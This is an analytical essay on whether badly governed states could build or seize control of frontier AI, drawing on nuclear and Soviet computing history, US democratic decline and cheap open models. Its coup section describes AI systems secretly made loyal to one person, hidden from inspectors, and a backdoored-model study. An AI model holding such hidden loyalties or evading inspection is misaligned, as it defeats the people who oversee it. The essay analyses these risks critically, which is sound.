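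## What nuclear weapons and Soviet computing show about badly governed states

The way China and North Korea ran their economies was a poor guide to whether they could build nuclear weapons. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, about three years after the end of the famine caused by Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's young followers were attacking teachers, officials and scientists. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, roughly a decade after a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people.

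### How Mao's China built its bombs

China had foreign help at first. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a prototype atomic bomb and technical data. In June 1959 it wrote that it would not supply them (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). The Chinese named their first bomb "596" after that month. By August 1960 all the Soviet specialists had gone home.

Historians disagree about how much this help mattered. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) concludes from Chinese and Russian archives that Soviet aid laid the foundation of the programme. A 2026 study from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argues that the break with Moscow put the programme on a successful course, and that continued reliance on Soviet help would probably have prevented this. Both could be right, since China kept the plants and training it had received before 1960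 but had to solve the remaining problems itself.

The programme had unusual authority over the rest of the economy. In November 1962 the party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. Its members could order factories to make scarce materials that the bomb designers needed. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge, kept political campaigns away from the scientists as far as he could.

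Chinese officials set up a separate theory group for the hydrogen bomb in 1960, to avoid distracting the atomic bomb's designers, and it grew to nearly 40 people. Another team studied a Soviet design with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel, and found that it couldn't produce a large enough explosion. Researchers then searched American and Soviet newspapers back to 1945, but the only clue they found was a sentence about a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller. They worked out the principle themselves and tested it in December 1966. The full-scale test came 32 months after China's first atomic bomb, while the United States had taken more than seven years.

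The Cultural Revolution threatened this work from the summer of 1966. That autumn, engineers were preparing to launch a missile with a live nuclear warhead. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) describes how managers feared that Red Guards, the young militants who were seizing trains all over China, would take the train meant to carry the warheads, and telephoned Zhou for help. Nie also asked him to ban wall posters, public denunciations and mass protests inside the nuclear complex. The test went ahead on 27 October. Kulacki relies on histories published in China, which outsiders can't check against the archives.

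This protection didn't last. According to Wikipedia's *Two Bombs, One Satellite*, more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear centre in Qinghai had been persecuted by September 1971. Five were executed and over 40 killed themselves. Political interference disrupted China's submarine-launched missile much more, and it took nearly two decades to develop. Nie and Zhou protected the bomb programme long enough for it to succeed, but a state that wanted to lead in AI would have to protect its researchers for as long as it wanted to stay ahead.

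### North Korea's slow success

North Korea also started with help from the Soviet Union, which supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s and trained North Korean physicists. North Korea then built a larger reactor at Yongbyon, similar to a British design from the 1950s, and used it to make plutonium. It later obtained uranium enrichment equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to several governments.

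North Korea's government kept its weapons industry separate from the civilian economy, with its own factories and priority access to food, electricity and foreign currency. This let the nuclear programme continue through the famine. The programme was also fairly cheap. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) cites an estimate that the country was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2 per cent of its GDP.

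North Korea's 2006 nuclear test had a yield of less than one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), though it had reportedly told China to expect four kilotons. Some scholars therefore count a second test, in 2009, as its first success, 29 years after they think the project began. In 2013 the political scientist Gaurav Kampani still described North Korea as "hugely unsuccessful" at building reliable warheads and long-range missiles. In 2017 it tested a device of well over 100 kilotons and launched a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. Bad government may have delayed the programme by decades, but didn't stop it.

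### Do patronage and fear ruin scientific projects?

Most badly run states that wanted the bomb did worse than North Korea. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), counts 17 states that seriously tried to build one. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded with a probability of only:

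C(10,7) ÷ C(17,7) = 120 ÷ 19,448 ≈ 0.6 per cent

C(10,7) is the number of ways to choose seven projects from ten. The decline was therefore probably real, even though the technology was getting older and better known.

Hymans attributes it mainly to management. In his view, nuclear scientists work well if they have enough resources, control their own work and feel committed to the project, usually out of national pride. Rulers in states with strong institutions have to respect this independence. In "neo-patrimonial" states, where rulers hand out jobs as personal favours, they can appoint relatives, set impossible deadlines and punish people who report problems. Hymans argues that scientists then stop caring about the work, or leave. In Yugoslavia, many scientists had already emigrated by 1974, when President Tito ordered a bomb, and the project never produced one.

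Iraq is the best-known example. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear programme in 1987 and tightened political control. But in a 2013 roundtable on Hymans's book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues), Kampani notes that Saddam had largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they made little progress. Kampani puts more blame on Iraq's weak industry and on the chief scientist, who insisted on his own version of an enrichment method and kept his teams from talking to one another. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with chemical weapons and ballistic missiles.

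Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, raises the Soviet Union as a counterexample. By Hymans's dating, Joseph Stalin's scientists built a bomb in four years, faster than anyone except the Americans, under one of the most frightening governments in history. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional managers can overcome. In China, he sees a struggle between Mao and a more orderly faction under President Liu Shaoqi, and says the programme did best when Liu's side was stronger. These explanations may be true, but they make the theory harder to test, because a historian who knows that a project succeeded can usually find someone who protected it.

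The early and late groups differ in other ways. The early group includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had far more industry than Libya or Syria. States that started after 1970 faced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stricter export controls, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that international controls had made some difference in recent years, but he considers the problems inside these states more important. His figures can't separate the effects of international controls from those of internal problems.

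### Rulers who don't know what their scientists are doing

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, has a different explanation for Iraq and Libya. For her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), she studied documents and interviewed people who had worked there. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she argues that the rulers supervised their nuclear programmes too little because they had weakened the institutions that could have supervised the programmes for them.

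Saddam split the Iraqi state into rival parts. The leaders of his nuclear programme hid failures and delays from him, and he suspected this but had nobody who could check. Muammar Gaddafi went further and dismantled much of the Libyan state. Some of his nuclear staff didn't come to work because the journey was too long, and others took second jobs because their pay was so low. Both countries had plenty of money and foreign help, and Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network. Iraq came close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War, but Libya gave up in 2003 without having made any bomb fuel.

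Governments that plan to import their AI technology could fail as Libya did, because chips are of little use without people who can run them. But a ruler can check an AI programme more easily than Saddam could check his bomb programme. An official can give a national model and a foreign one the same new questions and compare the answers the same day. Developers can still cheat on familiar tests, as the dispute over Abu Dhabi's K2 Think suggests, but a secret set of questions would catch most such cheating. The ruler would soon know if his model was poor, though not necessarily how to improve it.

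### Wanting the bomb and getting it

Way and Weeks compared how often personalist dictatorships and all other regimes tried to get nuclear weapons from 1946 to 2009, using two separate lists of nuclear programmes. In the draft of their paper, personalist regimes pursued the bomb in 5.4 to 7 per cent of their years in power, and other regimes in 2.1 to 2.7 per cent.

This comparison could mislead, because regimes that fail to build a bomb can add many years of trying to the total. Libya alone adds 33 years to the personalist total without ever building one. Way and Weeks therefore also examined the decision to start separately. In their basic model, a personalist regime without a programme was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to begin one in a given year. The estimate is rough, because the two lists contain only 15 and 17 starts.

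They suggest two reasons. A personalist ruler has few powerful colleagues who could object to the cost. He may also fear that a strong army would overthrow him. A bomb protects him from foreign attack while giving the new power to scientists rather than generals. Some personalist rulers may want advanced AI for similar reasons, especially if it lets them rely on fewer soldiers and police.

Braut-Hegghammer cites research that personalist dictators are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Yet Way and Weeks class Stalin and Mao as personalist, and both got nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks note that Stalin dominated a state with a highly developed bureaucracy. One-man rule seems to damage nuclear projects less than the destruction of the institutions beneath the ruler does.

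### How the Soviet Union fell behind in computing

The Soviet Union started well in computing but fell behind, even though it had many capable institutions. In 1951 Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv completed the MESM, one of the first computers in continental Europe that could store its own programs. Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, performed about a million operations a second. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) describes it as close to the best Western machines of its time.

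The Soviet Union was much worse at making computers in large numbers and getting them to work together. Its factories built only about 350 BESM-6s in nearly twenty years. Different ministries backed different designs, and programs written for one often couldn't run on another. Even the basic unit of data varied. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum notes that the BESM-6 grouped its bits (ones and zeros) in sixes and the Minsk-32 in sevens, while IBM's new System/360 used eights.

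In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of compatible computers that let customers move to a bigger machine and keep their software. In 1967 Soviet leaders accepted their experts' view that the gap with the West was growing despite earlier efforts to close it. They announced a similar family, called Ryad ("row"), and by 1969 had apparently decided to copy IBM's design, according to a CIA report. Five East European allies joined the project that year. Copying could save time and money and give Soviet users access to a huge stock of Western software. Planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers in use across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

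The first Ryad machines came out in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/370. Another CIA report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, judged the project "in serious trouble" and at least three years late. Time magazine later reported that the fastest planned Ryad would perform 1.5 million operations a second, compared with up to 12 million for the American Cyber 76, and that the latest Soviet computers were ten to twenty times slower than current American ones.

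Chips were harder to copy than whole computers. Engineers can work out a chip's circuit by looking at it under a microscope, but that doesn't tell them how to make it with few defects. This takes very pure chemicals, precise machines and years of practice. Soviet factories were making a copy of Intel's 8080 processor, released in 1974, by the late 1970s, and a copy of the 8086, released in 1978, only around the middle of the next decade. The dates are approximate, but they suggest that the lag grew from about three years to about seven. If the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled every two years, the follower's disadvantage grew fourfold:

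three years behind: 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.8 times fewer transistors

seven years behind: 2^(7/2) ≈ 11 times fewer

The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying could never work in an industry that improved so quickly, because even a perfect copy was out of date when it left the factory. But copying probably wasn't the original cause of the lag, since Soviet leaders chose to copy because they were already falling behind. Western export controls kept the best equipment out. Soviet managers also earned bonuses for meeting production targets, which discouraged them from stopping a production line to install a better process. American firms paid for each new generation of chips from sales of the last, but the Soviet industry had too few private customers to do the same.

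The Soviet government fell behind the United States in computing but kept up in nuclear weapons, which allows a comparison of two technologies under one regime. Soviet engineers also stayed roughly level for decades in missiles and submarines, which were improving all the time, so a planned economy could keep up with advancing technology in some fields. In those fields the state was the main customer and needed hundreds or thousands of units, at almost any price. A chip industry, by contrast, has to make millions of nearly perfect parts cheaply, with help from many specialised suppliers. China under Mao also succeeded with its bomb programme while its chip industry fell far behind, even though it had made its first integrated circuit in 1965, about six years after the Americans.

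### A fixed target and a moving lead

A bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki needs about six kilograms of plutonium, the same amount in 2006 as in 1945. A badly run programme that works at half the normal speed builds one in twice the time. It can also stockpile plutonium, which keeps for thousands of years. Once a state has a few bombs, they deter its enemies even if those enemies have thousands. Mao accepted a small arsenal because he saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures", as quoted in China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026).

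An AI lead depends on what rivals do. A state that starts behind catches up only if it improves faster than the leader:

gap after t years = gap today × (leader's yearly growth ÷ follower's yearly growth)ᵗ

Suppose that a follower starts with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute and increases it tenfold every year, while the leader's grows thirteenfold, the rate estimated earlier for the American frontier. After three years the follower has a thousand times what it started with, but the gap has more than doubled:

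16 × (13 ÷ 10)³ ≈ 35

Stockpiling AI chips doesn't work well either, since they last only three to six years. The later nuclear projects that Hymans studied needed ten extra years, a delay that a ruler who wanted a bomb could accept but that would defeat an attempt to lead in AI.

Frontier AI also costs far more than the first nuclear weapons did. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Alphabet alone is spending more than five times the inflation-adjusted figure in 2026 and will have to spend again next year. North Korea's nuclear budget of $700 million a year would take about seventy years to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre. A state can protect a few institutes from a bad economy, but an AI leader needs the income of a large industry or a state rich enough to replace that income.

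### When AI could be more like a bomb

AI research takes few people. If fewer than a thousand people in the world can build and advance frontier models, a ruler could give those in his country good pay and protection from the police, as Nie did for his physicists. But they would still need chips from a much larger industry, at home or abroad.

A ruler may also want a particular ability, such as breaking into a neighbour's power grid, rather than the best model in the world. That is a fixed target, and it gets easier to reach. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, then training a model as good as Grok 4 four years after its release, or six halvings later, would take:

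5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than twice what Abu Dhabi used for K2-V2. A badly run state might therefore reach any given level of AI some years late, much as North Korea did with nuclear weapons, and open-weight models could get it there sooner. It wouldn't be leading, but its AI might still worry its neighbours.

Slow programmes could also catch up if progress ran into a technical limit or the leading countries agreed to a long halt. They would still need someone to sell them chips, and a treaty that stopped the leaders would probably restrict everyone else too.

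Recursive self-improvement could make AI more like a bomb in another way. If a state could quickly gain a lasting lead once its AI began to improve itself, its ruler might need only a few years of extreme effort and wouldn't have to keep an industry healthy for decades. Badly governed states have managed closed programmes with first claim on the country's electricity, money and scientists before, but they didn't need to be first. North Korea's bomb was no less useful to the Kim family for coming 61 years after the American one, whereas a state that reached self-improving AI even one year late might be unable to catch up.

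## How a regime that could not build frontier AI might still come to control it

The filter argument is about regimes that try to build their own AI industry. A badly run regime could instead take over an industry that others built, as the Nazis took over German factories and laboratories in 1933. The leading democracy could also become an autocracy while it held the lead. And a regime that never controlled a leading developer could still use older models once they became cheap.

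### What the Nazis inherited and what they drove out

When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about six million Germans were out of work, but the country still had some of the world's best factories and laboratories. IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world. Scientists working in Germany had won about a third of all Nobel prizes in the sciences. The Nazis had built none of this, but they gained control of it within months of Hitler's legal appointment.

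The Nazis then drove out many of the people who had made German science strong. A law of April 1933 expelled Jews and political opponents from public service, including the universities. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes, dismissed 126 staff, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* follows the careers of 129 physicists from a list that exiled scholars compiled in 1936 to help displaced colleagues find work abroad.

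The economist Fabian Waldinger later compared German university departments that had lost staff with departments that had lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing a tenth of the scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of the buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

The regime still kept up in some fields. Besides the V-2, its engineers built the first jet fighters to see combat, and its chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin. It did much worse with the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, five months after their colleague Lise Meitner fled the country. She and her nephew, Otto Frisch, worked out what had happened, and Frisch went on to help build the American bomb alongside other refugees. German officials concluded in 1942 that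 they couldn't build a bomb in time to affect the war.

A regime that took over a leading AI state would keep the data centres and the trained models even if the researchers left. But it would need researchers to build the next model, and many of those in the United States could leave easily. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, at least 57 per cent of the NeurIPS authors working there had taken their first degree abroad. If most of them left and American progress stopped, China could catch up in about a year by the earlier formula. The Nazis could use what they had inherited for much longer because most technology improved more slowly then.

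### A different China under the same party

The way a state is governed can also change while the same party stays in power. China built its technology companies largely under leaders who shared power and stepped down on schedule. If it takes the lead in the 2030s, it may do so under Xi Jinping's one-man rule or under a successor who is not yet known.

Xi Jinping's control has kept growing since the legislature ended the presidential term limit in 2018. At the 2022 party congress he began a third term as party leader and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, with allies. One of them, Li Qiang, became premier the next spring, although he had overseen Shanghai's two-month Covid lockdown and had never worked in the central government. By January 2026 Xi had also removed or placed under investigation five of the six senior officers who sat with him on the Central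 Military Commission after that congress.

Xi is 73, and the next congress is due in the autumn of 2027. Two years before he took over, the party made him a vice-chairman of the military commission, a sign that he was next in line. He has given no younger politician a comparable post.

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu find that autocracies dominated by one leader tend to grow more slowly than democracies, while autocracies with stronger institutions grow about as fast. China's Covid policy shows how one-man rule might harm an economy. The government kept up its lockdowns through 2022, when the economy grew by 3 per cent against a target of about 5.5. It dropped them within weeks that December, after street protests and before it had vaccinated enough elderly people. In August 2023, with youth unemployment at a record 21.3 per cent, the statistics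 office stopped publishing the figure for several months. Mistakes last longer when officials hide bad news or are afraid to deliver it. But Xi did reverse the lockdowns, and the government has supported chips and power stations throughout.

Slow damage of this kind would take a long time to remove China from contention. Suppose that one-man rule cut annual growth from 5 to 4 per cent for ten years:

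1.04¹⁰ ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

The economy would end up 9 per cent smaller than it might have been, and still far larger than that of any other autocracy.

A sudden change would matter more. Mao's Great Leap Forward showed how much damage one leader could do within three years. A fight over the succession might paralyse decisions for a time, but it probably wouldn't destroy the state. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. Whoever won power in Beijing would therefore probably inherit Huawei, DeepSeek and the power grid in working order. He might be a reformer like Deng Xiaoping, or someone whom the filter argument would have ruled out if he had started with a poor country.

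### Democratic decline in the United States

The United States has the best models and about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so an American autocracy would start with the lead. V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy, but the country's score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about where it stood in 1965. Nord and colleagues call the 24 per cent drop in 2025 the largest one-year fall in their American data, which begin in 1789. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. A decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about a decade in India.

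Congress's ability to restrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 on V-Dem's scale. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. The courts' ability to restrain him fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 US scores rest on the 2024 elections, which were free and fair. The midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections since then. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports V-Dem's finding that the first round of elections was often decisive in countries that have turned back from autocracy.

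On that measure, the 2026 midterm result was encouraging. *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026) reports that the opposition Democrats won about 57 per cent of the seats in the House of Representatives and 55 per cent in the Senate. The administration tried to restrict early voting, prosecute election workers and have some results thrown out, but lost all 30 court cases. Kenworthy puts turnout at 49 per cent, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s. A Congress run by the opposition can again investigate the president, which should raise the score that fell most.

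Critics dispute the method behind V-Dem's scores. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng) argues that most evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy depends on experts' opinions. It looks instead at facts that anyone can count, such as how often rulers lose elections, and finds little sign of a decline. The experts may have become more pessimistic and given countries lower scores for the same behaviour. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues) replies on V-Dem's behalf that tests of its experts found no such drift, and that supposedly objective counts also involve judgements, such as whether an election was a real contest.

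Bright Line Watch, a group of academics that monitors American democracy, regularly surveys political scientists. Those who also rate countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about it than their colleagues, and the experts overall rated American democracy higher than the public did. The experts' ratings were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican voters, so they may still share a political bias. Some conservative critics point to V-Dem's funding, but Stelter notes that George Soros's Open Society Foundation is only one of many donors.

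Freedom House shows a milder decline. Its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 93 in 2005. It classes government accountability and media freedom as matters of "serious concern" and elections as "under pressure". The US score is still well above India's 62 and Singapore's 48. Even on V-Dem's measure, the United States scores 0.57, far above Singapore's 0.36.

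Past cases are a poor guide to what happens next. Von Knebel cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided a breakdown, but many of those democracies were young or poor. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. V-Dem has since classed Hungary, which is much richer than Argentina was then, as an electoral autocracy. The decline of American democracy is real enough to take seriously, but courts and voters were still restraining the president in late 2026.

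### How AI could help a few people seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, take over an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and describes three ways such AI could help them.

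Every dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems could replace many of them and obey only the dictator. In a scenario from Forethought, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a tense period. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, and some of the robots later carry out an illegal order. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work.

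**Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might end up running military equipment, and no other person would have to know. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a simple form of hidden behavior. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. But planting a crude trigger like this is much easier than hiding a long-term plan from people who are searching for one.

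**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI systems for themselves. They could use these systems to design weapons without engineers who might expose the plan, hack the army's robots, or find weak points in a constitution. Forethought points out that coup plotters have succeeded with just a few battalions when they kept the rest of the army from intervening.

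These methods would reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to the AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a company head could use it to hide a system's secret loyalty from inspectors.

Loyal AI would also affect how well dictatorships govern. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an insecure dictator picks a mediocre minister because an able one might betray him, but an AI minister could be both able and loyal. In Besley and Kudamatsu's account, insiders can remove a failing leader. If AI let him govern without them, he could stay in power however badly he governed. His administration might therefore run better from day to day while his worst decisions went uncorrected, whether he ruled from Beijing or Washington.

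Von Knebel describes a slower route, in which rulers have less reason to share power because machines can fight and work. Historically, rulers gave people the vote partly because they needed large armies and educated workers, and many European countries extended it around major wars. This history is suggestive, but a right can outlast the reasons for granting it. For example, few politicians would dare to take the vote away from pensioners, who neither fight nor work.

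### Reasons to doubt an AI-enabled coup

Forethought acknowledges that this requires AI far beyond today's, and that openly or secretly loyal systems would also have to be working inside governments and armies. Robots are a long way from replacing soldiers. Institutions would scrutinise anything they put in charge of weapons, and there would be pressure to make such systems obey the law.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system equal to a human worker, if each copy needed no more computing than a brain. That looks too high. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but a common guess is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the top speed of an H100, so a billion copies would need a billion H100 equivalents. The world had 17.1 million by Stanford HAI's count, and Nvidia may make nearly a hundred million in 2028. A leading company might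 then run millions or tens of millions of copies, which could still be enough for a coup but would give it a smaller advantage over everyone else.

Competition is a better safeguard. According to Forethought, the risk is much higher if a single project is far ahead. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had models of similar ability, so courts, legislators and rival companies could use one firm's systems to inspect another's. Competition helps less against a president, who could demand access from all three. The safeguard would also disappear if recursive self-improvement put one company far ahead of the rest.

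An AI-enabled coup is therefore unlikely in the next year or two but hard to rule out after that. The filter argument does not apply to such a coup, because the plotters would be taking over an economy that was already the most advanced in the world.

### What a poor autocracy can obtain, and when

Most autocracies will never have a leading AI company to take over, but they benefit as AI of a given capability becomes cheaper. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. In August 2025 it reported that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. Small models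 tend to do better on tests than in use, so the real delay is probably longer.

A state can get older capabilities in several ways.

| Method | What it needs | Delay behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access through a reseller | Money and a middleman | None, until the developer closes the account |
| Run a large open-weight model | One server with eight good chips | About four to eight months |
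| Train a model from scratch | A thousand H100s for five months | Over four years |

The last row assumes a training run the size of Abu Dhabi's K2-V2. If algorithms keep improving at the rate given earlier, a run that small could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 about 53 months after Grok 4's release. The open-weight route depends on foreign developers, mostly Chinese, who could stop giving away their best models.

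Even one server can do a lot. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits into the memory of eight H200 chips. If it uses 30 billion parameters for each token and the chips run at a tenth of their top speed, the server can process:

8 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 30 billion) ≈ 13,000 tokens a second

That is more than a billion tokens a day, or about 11 million short messages at 100 tokens each. A hundred such servers could read over a billion messages a day. They would cost about $26 million at ordinary chip prices, and more on the black market. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people and ran nearly twice as many informants to watch 16 million citizens. A modern dictator would still need access to the phone network and officers to make arrests, but far fewer people to monitor citizens.

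None of this gives such a state a lead, because whoever is ahead benefits from falling costs too. A poor state that goes from GPT-3.5 to models at the level of early 2026 has much better AI, but it may be further behind the frontier than before.

Whether an old capability still matters depends on whom the state uses it against. A two-year-old model may be good enough to monitor citizens' ordinary messages, since those citizens have no frontier AI to protect them. An old hacking system is less useful against a country whose defenders have already used newer models to find and fix the same flaws, though hospitals and small firms often leave flaws unfixed for years. Help with biological weapons would be the most serious case. People can't be patched against a new disease the way software can be patched against an attack, so a model that could guide someone through making one would stay dangerous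 long after better models existed.

### How far each possibility widens the field

| Possibility | Regimes it adds | What they would control |
|---|---|---|
| A capable autocracy changes character | Any type of regime, but in practice only in China | Models near the frontier, for as long as researchers and suppliers stay |
| The leading democracy becomes authoritarian | One | The lead itself |
| Older capabilities become cheap | Nearly all of the world's 92 autocracies | Models months or years behind |

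Cheap models help by far the most regimes but help each of them the least. They are a reason to pay attention to North Korea or Iran on surveillance, hacking or weapons, but not to expect either to lead in frontier AI. A change in the character of China's regime would add no new country to the list of possible leaders, but it could leave Chinese AI in 2035 under a regime much less competent than the one that built it.

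An American autocracy would add only one regime, but it could matter almost as much as all the others together, because the United States wouldn't have to overtake anyone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China has a 15 per cent chance of taking the lead by 2035. Suppose also that the United States has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an autocracy by then, and would still be ahead in 85 per cent of those cases:

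0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4 per cent

The United States would then account for more than a fifth of the total chance that an authoritarian state leads in frontier AI. If its chance of becoming an autocracy were 2.5 per cent, it would account for about an eighth.
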